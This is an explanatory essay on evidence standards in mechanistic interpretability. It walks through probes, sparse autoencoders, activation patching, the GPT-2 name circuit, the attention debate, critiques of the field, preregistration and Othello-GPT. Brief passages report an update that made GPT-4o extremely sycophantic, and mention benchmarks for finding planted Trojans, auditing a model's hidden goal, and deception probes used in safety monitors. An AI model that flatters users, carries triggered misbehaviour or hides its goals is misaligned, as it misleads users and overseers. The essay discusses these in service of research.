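# Rigour and speed in mechanistic interpretability: how much evidence a finding needs

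## What the dispute is about and the methods it concerns

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the internal computations by which a neural network produces its behaviour. Engineers design the training procedure, but training itself sets the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the network does, and nobody writes down the method that results. Researchers try to work out that method by examining the trained network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by 29 authors from companies, universities and research groups, compares this work to reverse engineering an engine or a piece of software by breaking it into parts, forming hypotheses about what each part does, and testing those hypotheses.

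The dispute is about how much testing a finding needs before others rely on it. Some researchers want causal tests, controls, statistical tests and replication first. Others put more weight on exploring quickly and posting results informally, because the field is young. Much of the work aims to make AI systems safer, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, so a wrong finding could give people false assurance about a system they depend on.

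### One sentence in one small model

A language model scores every possible next word in a text. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, gives "Mary" a high score after the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out to explain how the model does this. They picked this task, known as indirect object identification, because a short rule solves it: find the names, drop any that occurs twice, and output the one left.

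The model is good at the task, but how good depends on the measure. Wang and colleagues found that it scored the correct name above the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences of this kind. It gave the correct name an average probability of only 49%, because it also gives weight to words other than the two names. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) puts the model's accuracy at about 80%.

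The model turns each word into a long list of numbers, which 12 layers update in turn. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations. Each layer contains 12 attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another. So any of the 144 heads could in principle help to connect the second "John" with the first, or carry "Mary" to the end of the sentence.

### The basic methods

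A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property of the input from the model's activations. For the Mary sentence, a researcher could record the activations at the last word of a few thousand similar sentences, label each sentence with the name that occurs twice, and train the probe on some of them. If the probe then picks the right name for the rest, the activations contain that information in a form that a simple classifier can extract. This evidence is correlational, so it doesn't show whether the model uses the information.

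A sparse autoencoder (SAE) lets researchers look for features without choosing a property in advance, as they must with a probe. It is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each item matches one feature, meaning a property of the input that the model represents internally, often as a direction in its activations (a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across many numbers). Single neurons often don't match one feature. For example, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, describe a neuron in an image classifier that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers label each dictionary item by looking at the inputs that activate it most. Barez and colleagues warn that many of the resulting candidate features may play no causal role in the model, even though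 their names are plausible.

The other methods intervene on the model while it runs. Ablation removes a component's contribution, for example by setting it to zero or to its average, to test whether the behaviour suffers. Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from another input. A researcher might run the model on the Mary sentence, then on a version in which Mary gives the drink, copy one head's output from the second run into the first, and see whether the answer moves from "Mary" towards "John". If it does, that head's output carries something that distinguishes the two sentences and affects the answer. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations to change what the model does. Successful steering proves that the direction can influence the behaviour, but not that the model normally produces the behaviour that way. Barez and colleagues call such evidence much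 weaker than identifying the mechanism.

Researchers use the methods above to find and test explanations called circuits. A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections, plus the claim that this subset carries out a particular behaviour. The usual test is to disable everything outside the circuit and check whether the model still shows the behaviour.

### Four claims of rising strength

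These methods can all produce a true result that someone then reports as a stronger one. It helps to separate four claims, put here in terms of the Mary sentence:

1. The information is present: the activations reveal that "John" occurs twice.
2. The model uses it: that information affects the choice of "Mary".
3. A named mechanism produces the behaviour: particular heads detect the repetition, suppress "John" and copy "Mary".
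4. The mechanism is general: it works the same way in other sentences and in other models.

A probe that succeeds on fresh sentences is enough to show that a feature is present in the model, but it is easy to infer too much from that success. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, prefer circuits to probes partly because a probe can pick up features that the model never uses. For example, a probe on the Mary sentence could probably detect that the scene is a store, even though the store has no bearing on who gets the drink.

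Researchers have to intervene on a model to show what it uses. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on Mary sentences and replaced the output of one head at a time with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names. They let each change reach the final scores without passing through other heads. Only a few heads, all in the final layers, made much difference. Three of them pushed the answer towards the correct name and two pushed against it. But when the team removed the three helpful heads together, the gap between the scores for the two names shrank by only 5%, because other heads compensated. Researchers who had only removed the heads would have concluded that the three hardly matter.

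A claim about a mechanism needs an account of what each part does and evidence that the parts together do the job. Wang and colleagues propose that some heads detect that "John" has occurred before, others use this to direct the last step away from "John", and the three helpful heads copy the name that remains. The team tested these roles separately. Given a name, the copying heads put that name among their top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The whole circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. It kept 87% of the full model's score gap between the two names when the team replaced everything outside it with averages.

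The 87% match is not enough on its own, because a cruder circuit with fewer heads matched the model about as well. The team therefore added a harder test, completeness, which removes the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and checks whether the two still behave alike. They did when the team removed heads at random or removed a whole class. When the team searched for the most damaging sets of heads, the circuit and the model differed by nearly as much as the original score gap. Wang and colleagues also list checks on two classes of heads that they left out for lack of time. There is therefore good evidence that the three-step story describes much of what happens in the model, but it isn't a complete account.

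A finding can also be tested for generality, first across inputs. The rule "drop any name that occurs twice" should fail if both names occur twice. Wang and colleagues tried such sentences on the model, and its error rate rose from 0.7% to 23%. A control with a third "John" instead of a second "Mary" gave 0.4%, so the extra words alone did not cause the rise. The rule correctly predicted a weakness, but not that the model would still be right most of the time.

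Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, took up that puzzle by inserting a remark, such as "Mary was happy", between the trip to the store and the giving of the drink, so that both names occur twice. GPT-2 small preferred the correct name about 89% of the time, and the circuit on its own did better than the full model, with a score gap of 2.72 against 2.12. The circuit did better because of how it was tested. Disabling every path outside it had left the second "John" as the only word that could reach the heads that detect repetition, so those heads always marked "John" for suppression, which happened to be right. When the team searched for circuits afresh on the new sentences, they recovered all the original heads plus some extra connections, so the components carried over to new inputs even though the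 simple rule used to describe them did not.

The evidence is thinner across models. Tigges and colleagues followed circuits through the training of Pythia models, an openly available family, at sizes from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Individual heads changed during training and between sizes, but the overall algorithm for the Mary task tended to stay the same. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, compared three models of about a billion active parameters from different families and found less agreement. Removing heads that attend to the previous word lowered the Pythia model's accuracy by 82 percentage points but did not lower the accuracy of the other two. One of those depended most on the heads that suppress the repeated name, and the other on the heads that copy the remaining one. This result calls for caution because Xu also reports that GPT-2 small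 prefers the correct name only 57% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with the 99.3% reported by Wang and colleagues. For now, there is decent support for a shared algorithm within one family of models, but whether different families share one is an open question.

### What checking costs, and what skipping it costs

Tigges and colleagues report that researchers seldom use the completeness test because it is complicated and takes a lot of computation. In their own study, they accepted any circuit that recovered at least 80% of the model's performance, found their circuits with a fast approximation to patching, and left the two largest Pythia models out of the circuit search to save computation. These choices were reasonable because the team was searching for circuits at many points in the training of several models, and slower methods would have made the study impossible.

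Barez and colleagues want researchers to judge every method on five criteria: whether its scores match causal effects, how much of the behaviour it covers, how stable it is, whether the parts it identifies are necessary and sufficient, and whether people can use the explanation. They concede that these tests may take too many resources for large studies, and that the thresholds for passing may lack any theoretical basis.

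That second concession matters as much as the money. A field that sets its standards early may choose the wrong ones, which people then optimise for. If everyone had agreed in 2022 that a circuit counts as verified once it recovers most of the model's performance, the crude circuit would have passed. The circuit on sentences with both names repeated would also have passed, scoring above 100% for a reason unrelated to how the model works.

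The other side consists of people who build on a result. Barez and colleagues complain that papers often report hand-picked examples and leave out failures, and that many never compare a new method with a simple alternative. They add that the field rewards persuasive explanations over faithful ones, which match what the model computes. These errors carry over into work that relies on the result. Someone who reads "a probe detects deception" as "we know how the model deceives" may build a safety monitor believing the second claim when the evidence supports only the first. The first is a claim of presence, the weakest of the four.

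### A field without agreed standards

In a mature science, researchers could settle much of this dispute by pointing to shared standards. Interpretability researchers often call their field preparadigmatic, meaning that it lacks agreed basic concepts, methods and standards of evidence. The term goes back to Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science who wrote *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. Kuhn thought that researchers struggle to be productive in such a period.

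Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI, applied the description to interpretability in March 2020. They saw no consensus on what to study, how to study it or how to judge the results, and they considered three models the field could borrow. Deep learning researchers tended to want a benchmark, a standard task that scores each interpretability method. Human-computer interaction researchers leaned towards user studies, which measure how well an explanation serves the people who use it. Olah and colleagues argued for natural science, in which researchers treat a network as something like an organism and make falsifiable claims about it. They objected that existing evaluation often measured whether a method was useful, not whether its findings were true.

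They also argued that few people worked this way because it is very hard to say anything reliably true about a whole network. They therefore studied tiny circuits. A researcher who understands such a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights (the numbers that set the strength of its connections) are changed. They acknowledged that statements about small circuits cover far less than statements about the model's behaviour. They hoped that enough small statements would eventually add up to large ones, but this remains unconfirmed.

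*Zoom In* has elements of both rigour and speed. Olah and colleagues gave seven lines of evidence for a family of neurons that respond to curves in images, including testing the neurons on artificial curves, rotating real images until the next neuron in the family responded instead, and rebuilding the detector by hand from their understanding of it. But they presented the much bigger claim, that similar features and circuits form across different networks, as speculation and called their evidence for it anecdotal. They also defended qualitative results, arguing that the discovery of cells was one.

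Most people in the dispute want some mix of rigour and speed. Wang and colleagues ran causal tests and a control, admitted what they had skipped, and published. Neel Nanda, a prominent researcher in the field, presented their paper in *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild* as an example of how to reverse engineer a real model rigorously. People disagree about whether the checks should come before or after others see the result, how much checking is needed, and who should do it. Two groups split the work on the Mary circuit. The first identified the 26 heads and measured the 87%, and two years later the second found out what the circuit does when both names occur twice.

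## What critics from language processing and explainable AI ask for

The lack of agreed standards in mechanistic interpretability frustrates researchers in natural language processing (NLP) and explainable AI, two neighbouring fields where people had already argued about many of the same problems. NLP researchers build and study software that handles human language. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) trace NLP's close studies of neural networks back to 2016. Explainable AI researchers try to give people reasons for a system's decisions, for example by highlighting the words or pixels that mattered most.

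Both fields adopted popular methods that turned out to be unreliable, and developed checks in response. By 2020 their researchers knew to compare probes with proper baselines, to test a method on a network with random weights, to confirm correlations by intervening on the model, and to say whether they were offering an accurate explanation or only a convincing one. Critics from these fields complain that mechanistic researchers ignored much of this.

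### Plausible and faithful explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. An explanation can be one without the other. If developers train a text generator on human-written explanations and attach it to a classifier, the generator will produce sensible reasons for every decision, but nothing ties those reasons to what the classifier computed. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes a convincing but unfaithful explanation for the model's real reasoning. In a follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they call the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue.

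Some natural-looking tests can't show whether an explanation reflects the model's reasons. Asking people to rate an explanation measures only its plausibility, because anyone who knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Checking whether explanations help people do a task also fails. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because the explanations look nicer when the model is right, even though the highlighted words would have nothing to do with the model's reasons.

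The remaining tests rest on assumptions, which Jacovi and Goldberg list without endorsing. One is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. This is awkward for mechanistic interpretability. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that a common reason for looking inside a model is that many different algorithms can produce the same outputs. If so, matching outputs cannot show that an explanation describes the right algorithm.

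Jacovi and Goldberg also objected to pass-or-fail verdicts. Every explanation simplifies, so every explanation will be wrong on some input. They wanted researchers to report how faithful an explanation is, and for which tasks and inputs. Wang and colleagues came close to this by reporting how well the Mary circuit did on each of several tests.

### The attention debate

A dispute in 2019 had already shown why the distinction matters. Many language models of the time read a text word by word, then used attention to set how much each position counted towards the output. The weights add up to one, so researchers could display them as a heat map over the text, and many presented the heavily weighted words as the reasons for the output. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether this interpretation was justified.

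Jain and Wallace first compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: how sensitive the output is to a small change in the word, and how much the output changes when the word is deleted. They used a rank correlation, on which 0 means no agreement and 1 perfect agreement. For film reviews, the correlation was about 0.37 with the sensitivity measure and 0.3 with the deletion measure. In a simpler model that processes each word separately, the correlation with the sensitivity measure rose to about 0.65. They suspect that agreement is lower in the more complex model because it mixes information between words before it applies attention. The numbers stored at the position of "waste" then also contain information about the words around it, so a weight on that position is not simply a weight on that word.

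Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights and left the rest of the model alone. In one negative review, the model's attention focused on the word "waste". They found a very different set of weights that focused on "was", and the output stayed at 0.01, meaning almost certainly negative. Shuffling the weights at random typically changed the output by only 0.006. For many texts in every dataset, they could find very different weights that barely changed the output, though not for most records of patients with diabetes, where a few telltale words determine the prediction. They warned against building "just-so stories" on attention weights, but conceded that the trained model might be unlikely to produce the alternative weights and that a prediction may have several good explanations.

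*Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) accepts the first test but criticizes the second. The film reviews in the data average 179 words. Someone who can freely set 179 weights for each review can easily keep the single output number unchanged. The trained model can't choose each review's weights independently, because it computes them all with the same parameters.

Wiegreffe and Pinter added controls. They first set all the attention weights equal, and on two news datasets the model did almost as well as before. Attention contributed very little on those datasets, so they could not be used to test whether it explains the model's predictions. They then retrained the same model from eight random starting points to measure how much attention varies between runs, and on some medical records it varied a lot. Finally, they trained new models to match the original predictions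 while attending to different words. They succeeded, but the new attention patterns could not differ from the originals as much as Jain and Wallace's did without changing the predictions.

In their last check, they gave the weights to a simpler model that processes each word in isolation. On film reviews, this model scored 0.905 out of 1 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from a model trained to attend differently. The original weights therefore contain information about which words matter, but this result doesn't show that the original model uses that information.

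Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the answer depends on whether one wants a plausible or a faithful explanation, and that their results should worry anyone looking for a single faithful one. Jain and Wallace's warning therefore still held, although their most striking evidence turned out to be exaggerated. Circuits raise the same problem. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) cites work arguing that several circuits can match the same behaviour equally well.

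### Two communities studying the same models

Wiegreffe returned to the subject five years later with Naomi Saphra, to explain why two groups were studying the same models and often overlooking each other's work. They found four meanings of "mechanistic". In the strict sense, it describes research that identifies causal mechanisms inside a network. People also use it for any study of a network's internals, for any work from one particular community, and for interpretability as a whole.

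Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, when interpretability mostly meant highlighting the pixels that influenced an image classifier. Studying circuits was new in that setting. But in 2021 the research moved to language models, where NLP researchers already studied neurons, attention and internal representations. Many of the newcomers came from outside NLP, drawn by worries about catastrophic risks from AI. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their work on forums, on chat servers and at invitation-only workshops, and many NLP researchers did not know it existed.

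Some of the work that followed rediscovered earlier research. Neel Nanda credited activation patching to a 2022 paper in a popular guide, but Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that two groups, led by Jesse Vig and Atticus Geiger, had applied it to neural networks in 2020. NLP researchers had also been looking for sparse, readable codes in word representations since at least 2018, years before SAEs became popular. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of the main NLP workshop on interpretability, complained publicly that one paper ignored about five years of research, including direct precedents and better baselines.

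Some of this evidence is irritated social media posts, and Saphra and Wiegreffe come from NLP themselves. But the dates are easy to check, and the dispute is about more than credit, because a researcher who doesn't know that a method already exists won't know how it failed before. Saphra and Wiegreffe do acknowledge new results. Work on induction heads, which help a model continue repeated patterns, explained how pairs of attention heads cooperate, whereas earlier studies had mostly described heads one at a time.

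### Casper's critique from inside AI safety

Stephen Casper, then a PhD student at MIT, made a related argument to safety researchers in the *Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, a series of blog posts he discussed on a podcast (Filan, 2023). He asked whether mechanistic tools help anyone find or fix problems in real systems, and thought most of the research had avoided the question.

One complaint was about hand-picked cases. Researchers had published striking synthetic images that show what a neuron responds to, but the images for randomly chosen neurons are usually much murkier. Casper also objected when researchers picked out a few neurons whose connections suggest a neat story without correcting for all the others they could have picked. A story found this way is a good hypothesis, but it needs further tests to become a finding.

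Casper's objection to toy tasks applies to the Mary sentence, which follows a short rule that makes the mechanism much easier to guess. People use neural networks for problems that no short rule solves, so success on easy tasks may not carry over to them. The papers also rarely explained how they chose their tasks, so readers can't tell how many others the researchers tried.

Above all, Casper wanted mechanistic methods to be judged on the same measures as other methods. Finding a subnetwork that performs a task is less impressive than it sounds, because researchers have "trained" networks just by deleting the parameters that don't help. Casper helped build a benchmark that tests whether interpretability tools help people find Trojans (misbehaviour planted in a network and set off by a specific trigger). Casper still praised the ablation tests of Wang and colleagues, and wanted exploratory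 work to continue as a smaller share of the total effort.

One valid objection is that toy problems have often led scientists to theories that work on real ones, but researchers do eventually have to produce those theories. By December 2025, Nanda and colleagues were disappointed by the progress of ambitious mechanistic work, including their own, as they wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They now want each project to have a task that gives empirical feedback, such as working out the hidden goal of a specially prepared model. This is close to what Casper had asked for.

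Interpretability research has a mixed record of usefulness. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) lists several improvements to AI models that came out of interpretability, including new architectures inspired by induction heads. But Christopher Potts, who works on interpretability at Stanford, could not point to a success in safety. When an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour, and as far as is publicly known, no study of its internals helped to diagnose or fix the problem.

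One self-described sceptic in the safety community has seen an improvement since the series of articles on circuits that began with *Zoom In*. The sceptic considered much of the early work to be just-so stories, as Jain and Wallace had said of work on attention. Casper's view is compatible with this, faulting *Zoom In* for its hand-picked circuits but finding a later study of curve detectors in the same series very thorough.

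### Grading the methods in 2026

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, turn these complaints into three requirements. A claim should be falsifiable, so that a targeted test could prove it wrong. It should be reproducible, which by their definition means that researchers find the same mechanism again across runs and on unfamiliar inputs. It should also be predictive, so that researchers can use it to say in advance what the model will do under new conditions. They grade four families of methods and find that none meets all three requirements.

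| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts defined by experts, then bases its decision on them. If the model gets a concept wrong when reading a knee X-ray, a doctor can correct it and see whether the diagnosis improves, but the concepts rarely transfer to other tasks. SAEs fail on reproducibility because the features they learn depend on the training data. In one case, researchers found a feature for refusing requests in an SAE trained on chat data, but not in one trained on web text.

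An example from translation shows why unfamiliar inputs are required. A model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish has to choose a gender. Suppose one neuron drives the choice of the masculine form, and every doctor in the training data is a man. The neuron could represent "doctor", which would make the model biased, or it could represent "male". Testing the model on sentences like those in the training data can't distinguish these two possibilities.

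The grades are rough. Lee and colleagues give no scoring procedure, and they grade whole families of methods, although falsifiability is a property of particular claims. Wiegreffe and Pinter ran tests that claims about attention could fail, which is hard to reconcile with a flat "no" on falsifiability. Activation patching has no row of its own, but Lee and colleagues criticise interventions elsewhere because the same one often works on some inputs and not on others, or changes several behaviours at once.

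People inside the field are now asking for similar things. Lan and colleagues list hand-picked examples, missing sanity checks and missing causal tests among the field's common pitfalls. They think the field was right to start free-form when it was new and nobody knew what good practice looked like, but they also think researchers now have enough experience to agree on minimal standards.

### How well the replies hold up

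Mechanistic researchers often answer that they intervene on the model, whereas earlier researchers mostly looked for correlations. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, describe older interpretability as relying mainly on inputs and outputs, or on methods that neglect a model's internal structure. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, give an example of what intervention adds. Researchers asked Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and their analysis suggested that the model first identified Texas. They then ran a test that could have exposed a wrong explanation: they replaced the Texas feature with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

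However, the reply is weak as an account of earlier research. Jain and Wallace also intervened, by changing the attention weights and observing the output. Saphra and Wiegreffe list many older NLP studies that checked their findings causally, and observe that current mechanistic research rarely refers to causality. Interventions can also be disputed. Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the model that computes them, and Lan and colleagues similarly worry that activation patching can push a model into unnatural states and produce spurious results.

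Some of the newest methods also depend less on intervention. In Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, from 2026, one network turns an activation into English text and a second turns the text back into an activation. Training rewards a close match between the two activations. Šekrst and Geld object that a match only shows that the text contains enough information to identify the activation, and that the text could still describe the activation wrongly. Anthropic's researchers backed up their case studies with other methods, so the objection applies mostly to people who trust the text without other evidence.

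The critics' own fields had the same faults. Jain and Wallace admit that one of them had presented attention as a source of interpretability. Some early probes seemed to extract more from random representations than from trained ones, and explainable AI had image heat maps that failed basic sanity checks. The older literature is worth reading because the critics had found these faults and published remedies before mechanistic researchers turned to language models.

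Potts offers a broader defence of the field in *Methodological disaster zone* (2026), a set of annotated rap lyrics about its quarrels. Potts does not concede that interpretability is in worse shape than other areas of AI, and thinks its researchers worry more about their methods. Potts compares it with post-training, the later stage of training that shapes a model's behaviour, where nobody declared a crisis after reports that some breakthroughs came from contaminated data.

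That is one example, and the two fields differ. A training method that doesn't work will probably show up in the model's performance sooner or later, while a wrong explanation can go unnoticed for years. Potts's own notes also support the critics on many specifics. Researchers converged on SAEs in 2024 without a record of empirical successes. Anthropic's best-known demonstration of SAEs made a model bring up the Golden Gate Bridge in every answer, but didn't compare this with simply prompting the model to do so. Potts has a stake, as a co-author of a benchmark on which simple baselines outperformed SAEs, and admits to some sour grapes. By Potts's account, most negative evaluations of SAEs had little influence until influential insiders began to criticise them too.

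## Exploring quickly, then testing on fresh data

The checks that critics ask for can only be applied to a claim, and researchers at the start of a project often don't have one. They have a model that does something odd and hundreds of places to look. Demanding controls and statistics at that point would mostly slow them down. A common solution is for researchers to explore quickly until they have a hypothesis, then test it carefully on data they haven't used yet.

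### Nanda's four stages

*How I Think About My Research Process* (Nanda, 2025) divides a project into ideation, exploration, understanding and distillation. Ideation means choosing a problem. This can be quick, especially if a mentor suggests one, but the researcher needs to know what others have already found.

The only aim of exploration is to gain information. The researcher plots activations, tries interventions on single prompts and follows up whatever looks strange. Nanda doesn't mind if people believe false things for a while, as long as new results come in fast enough to expose the mistakes. He thinks beginners often get stuck at this stage because they assume they should already have a hypothesis and an obvious next step.

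The understanding stage begins once the researcher can write down a hypothesis and has some idea what evidence would count for or against it. Nanda gives the example of a hypothesis that a chat model stores a summary of the user's request at the marker that ends the user's turn. The researcher now aims to convince themselves, which takes stronger evidence than exploring did. Nanda wants researchers to rely on measurements rather than striking cases, draw examples at random, compare against strong baselines and look for bugs. A good experiment should give different results depending on which of several plausible hypotheses is true.

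Distillation means turning the findings into a few claims and convincing a sceptical reader. This is harder than convincing oneself, because the reader hasn't seen all the small results that persuaded the researcher. Writing up also tends to reveal missing experiments, which can send the project back a stage or two.

To work quickly, Nanda advises trying ideas on the smallest suitable model, running a crude experiment before a long conclusive one, and asking how to find out as early as possible whether an idea is doomed. He insists just as much on scepticism, and estimates that at least half of papers are basically useless because their authors weren't sceptical enough. He says he often dismisses a paper because nobody tested a simple, boring explanation. In a 2023 interview, The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, he describes getting nervous when an experiment goes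 well and then trying to break his own hypothesis. He also says undirected exploration has been his most productive way of working.

This is one successful researcher's account of what works for him, and he presents it that way. He also warns that moving fast is much easier for people experienced enough to know which shortcuts are safe.

### Why the same data can't do both jobs

The later stages need fresh data because exploration involves picking the most promising result out of many. For example, suppose a researcher removes each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads in turn, on the same 20 Mary sentences, and counts how often the score for the correct name falls. If no head has any consistent effect, each removal raises or lowers the score at random, like a coin toss.

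If the researcher had picked one head in advance, the chance of seeing the score fall on 16 or more of the 20 sentences would be about 0.6%. But with 144 heads to choose from, the chance that at least one reaches 16 is 1 − (1 − 0.0059)^144, or about 57%, if their results are independent. The best head will typically score about 16 out of 20, which looks like an 80% success rate, but the same head will average 10 on 20 new sentences.

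Picking the best result exaggerates real effects too. If removing any one of ten heads lowers the score on 70% of sentences, the best of the ten will average about 17 out of 20 in the first round but only about 14 out of 20 on new sentences. A researcher who relies on the first round will overestimate how much that head matters.

Running fewer tests doesn't fully solve the problem. A researcher might look at the activations, notice one promising head and test only that one on the same sentences. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) summarises the "garden of forking paths" argument from statistics, that a choice made after seeing the data can invalidate even a single test's p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect). In this example, the researcher would have picked a different head if the data had been different.

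Using the results to decide when to stop has a similar effect. Asiaee (2026) points out in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* that interpretability researchers often look at their results after 100, 500 or 1,000 interventions and then decide whether to continue. Ordinary confidence intervals assume that the number of interventions was fixed in advance. For a score between 0 and 1, a standard bound requires ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.05²), or about 738 interventions, to estimate the average to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. Asiaee also gives intervals that stay valid however often researchers look at the results. After 738 interventions, the simplest version is about twice as wide, at plus or minus 0.11, though a more elaborate one reduces the difference.

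Testing a finding on fresh data doesn't require knowing how many tests were run during exploration. Statistical corrections for multiple tests can also help, but they do require that number, and nobody can count every plot they glanced at during a week of exploration.

### Keeping the two phases apart

The practical routine starts with logging every experiment, including the failures, with the prompts and settings used. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) recounts a similar proposal in psychology, by Simmons and colleagues, that researchers disclose their data collection plan, every variable and condition, and how they filtered the data. Keeping a log takes a few minutes a day and lets readers see that the promising head was picked from 144.

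The researcher then writes down the claim. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) describes a useful format for this, designed for AI agents that study the parts of a circuit. Each hypothesis has to specify what the component computes, which positions in the text it works on and what it contributes to later steps. If a test refutes a hypothesis, the agent has to address why before proposing the next one.

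A human researcher should also write down what result would refute the claim. For a head in the Mary circuit, the plan might read: "On 500 new sentences, replacing this head's output with its output from a sentence where Mary gives the drink will move the answer towards 'John' at least 80% of the time. The claim fails if this happens less than 60% of the time, or if replacing the output of a random head from the same layer works as often." The thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, but setting them in advance prevents the researcher from adjusting them to fit the result.

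Next, the researcher freezes the prompts and the metric, because small choices can change the answer. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) argues that evidence for circuits does not survive a switch between equally defensible analyses. The researcher must do any tuning, such as choosing the strength of an intervention, on the prompts used for exploration.

The final tests can then get harder. New sentences from the same template, with different names and objects, show whether the first result was luck. A second template shows whether the result depends on the wording. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites research in which paraphrasing the prompts markedly changed the circuit a discovery method found. A second model tests whether the mechanism is general. A claim that passes only the first test may still be true, but only of that template or model.

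If a researcher revises a claim to fit a disappointing result on held-out prompts, those prompts become exploratory data, and the revised claim needs to be tested on new ones. New prompts are easy to make for the Mary task, because a template and a list of names produce thousands of sentences. When data is scarce, as with records of real misbehaviour by a deployed model, the researcher has to set some aside before looking at any of it.

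### Preregistration

Preregistration lets outsiders see whether exploration and testing were kept separate. Researchers deposit a dated copy of their plan before they collect the data, so readers can compare it with what the researchers did. In the cognitive science paper *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026), the plan fixed the statistical model, the single quantity that would decide the hypothesis and the rule by which the hypothesis could fail. It also listed extra checks that could probe the result but could not reverse a failure. The researchers logged their departures from the plan separately.

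Preregistration suits interpretability less well than psychology. A psychologist registers a plan before the participants arrive, but an interpretability researcher usually has the model already and could run the planned test in a few minutes, see that it works, and then register it. The registration date is therefore weaker evidence that the plan came before the result, unless the test uses a model that the researcher couldn't access earlier or somebody else runs the test.

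A bigger problem is that the hypothesis keeps changing. Nanda advises researchers who are exploring to put most of their probability on explanations they haven't thought of yet, and nobody can register a test of those in advance. A fixed plan can also commit researchers to a bad test. If Wang and colleagues had registered removal as the deciding test for the three heads that copy the name, they would have had to dismiss those heads, because other heads compensate when they are removed.

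The sensible compromise is to explore first, then preregister only the experiment that will decide the main claim. A researcher can explore for weeks without a plan, and the preregistration can be a single page. If the experiment turns out to be flawed, the researcher can say so, report the result anyway and preregister a better one on new data.

### Othello-GPT

Nanda's work on a model that plays the board game Othello shows both phases clearly, because he published his exploration first and a more careful test later. Players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. A new disc flips any line of the opponent's discs that it traps against another of the player's own. Discs can change colour many times, so it is hard to work out the current position from a list of moves.

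In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The model was given only lists of moves, yet its top predicted move was illegal just 0.01% of the time. To find out whether it kept track of the board, the team trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes, which look for a fixed direction in the activations, were wrong at least 20% of the time, only slightly better than the 27% error on a network with random weights. Nonlinear probes, which are small neural networks, had an error rate as low as 1.7%.

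The team then tested whether the model used this information. They adjusted the activations until the nonlinear probe's output for one square changed to a different disc, and compared the model's top moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Across 1,000 positions, the model averaged 0.12 errors per position, against 2.68 without the adjustment. The method also worked on 1,000 positions that can't occur in a real game. This is strong evidence that the model uses some representation of the board.

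Li and colleagues also concluded, on weaker evidence, that the representation appeared to be "nonlinear in an essential way". They inferred this because linear probes had failed, but they had tried only one set of labels for the board: black, white and empty.

Nanda was suspicious because the methods seemed too powerful. Many researchers expect models to represent features as directions, in which case a linear probe should be enough. Chris Olah had predicted this in a discussion with Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote the original paper and expected the representation to be truly nonlinear. Nanda calls Olah's prediction preregistered, though it was informal.

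Nanda's *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* describes about 20 hours of work in early 2023. He began without a specific hypothesis about how the model stores the board. While patching activations between similar games, he noticed that some neurons were active on every other move. One neuron responded to a white disc on square D1 and a black disc on E2 when Black was about to move, and to the opposite colours when White was. In both cases, the player about to move owned E2 and the opponent owned D1. Nanda guessed that the model represents each disc as "mine" or "yours" relative to the current player.

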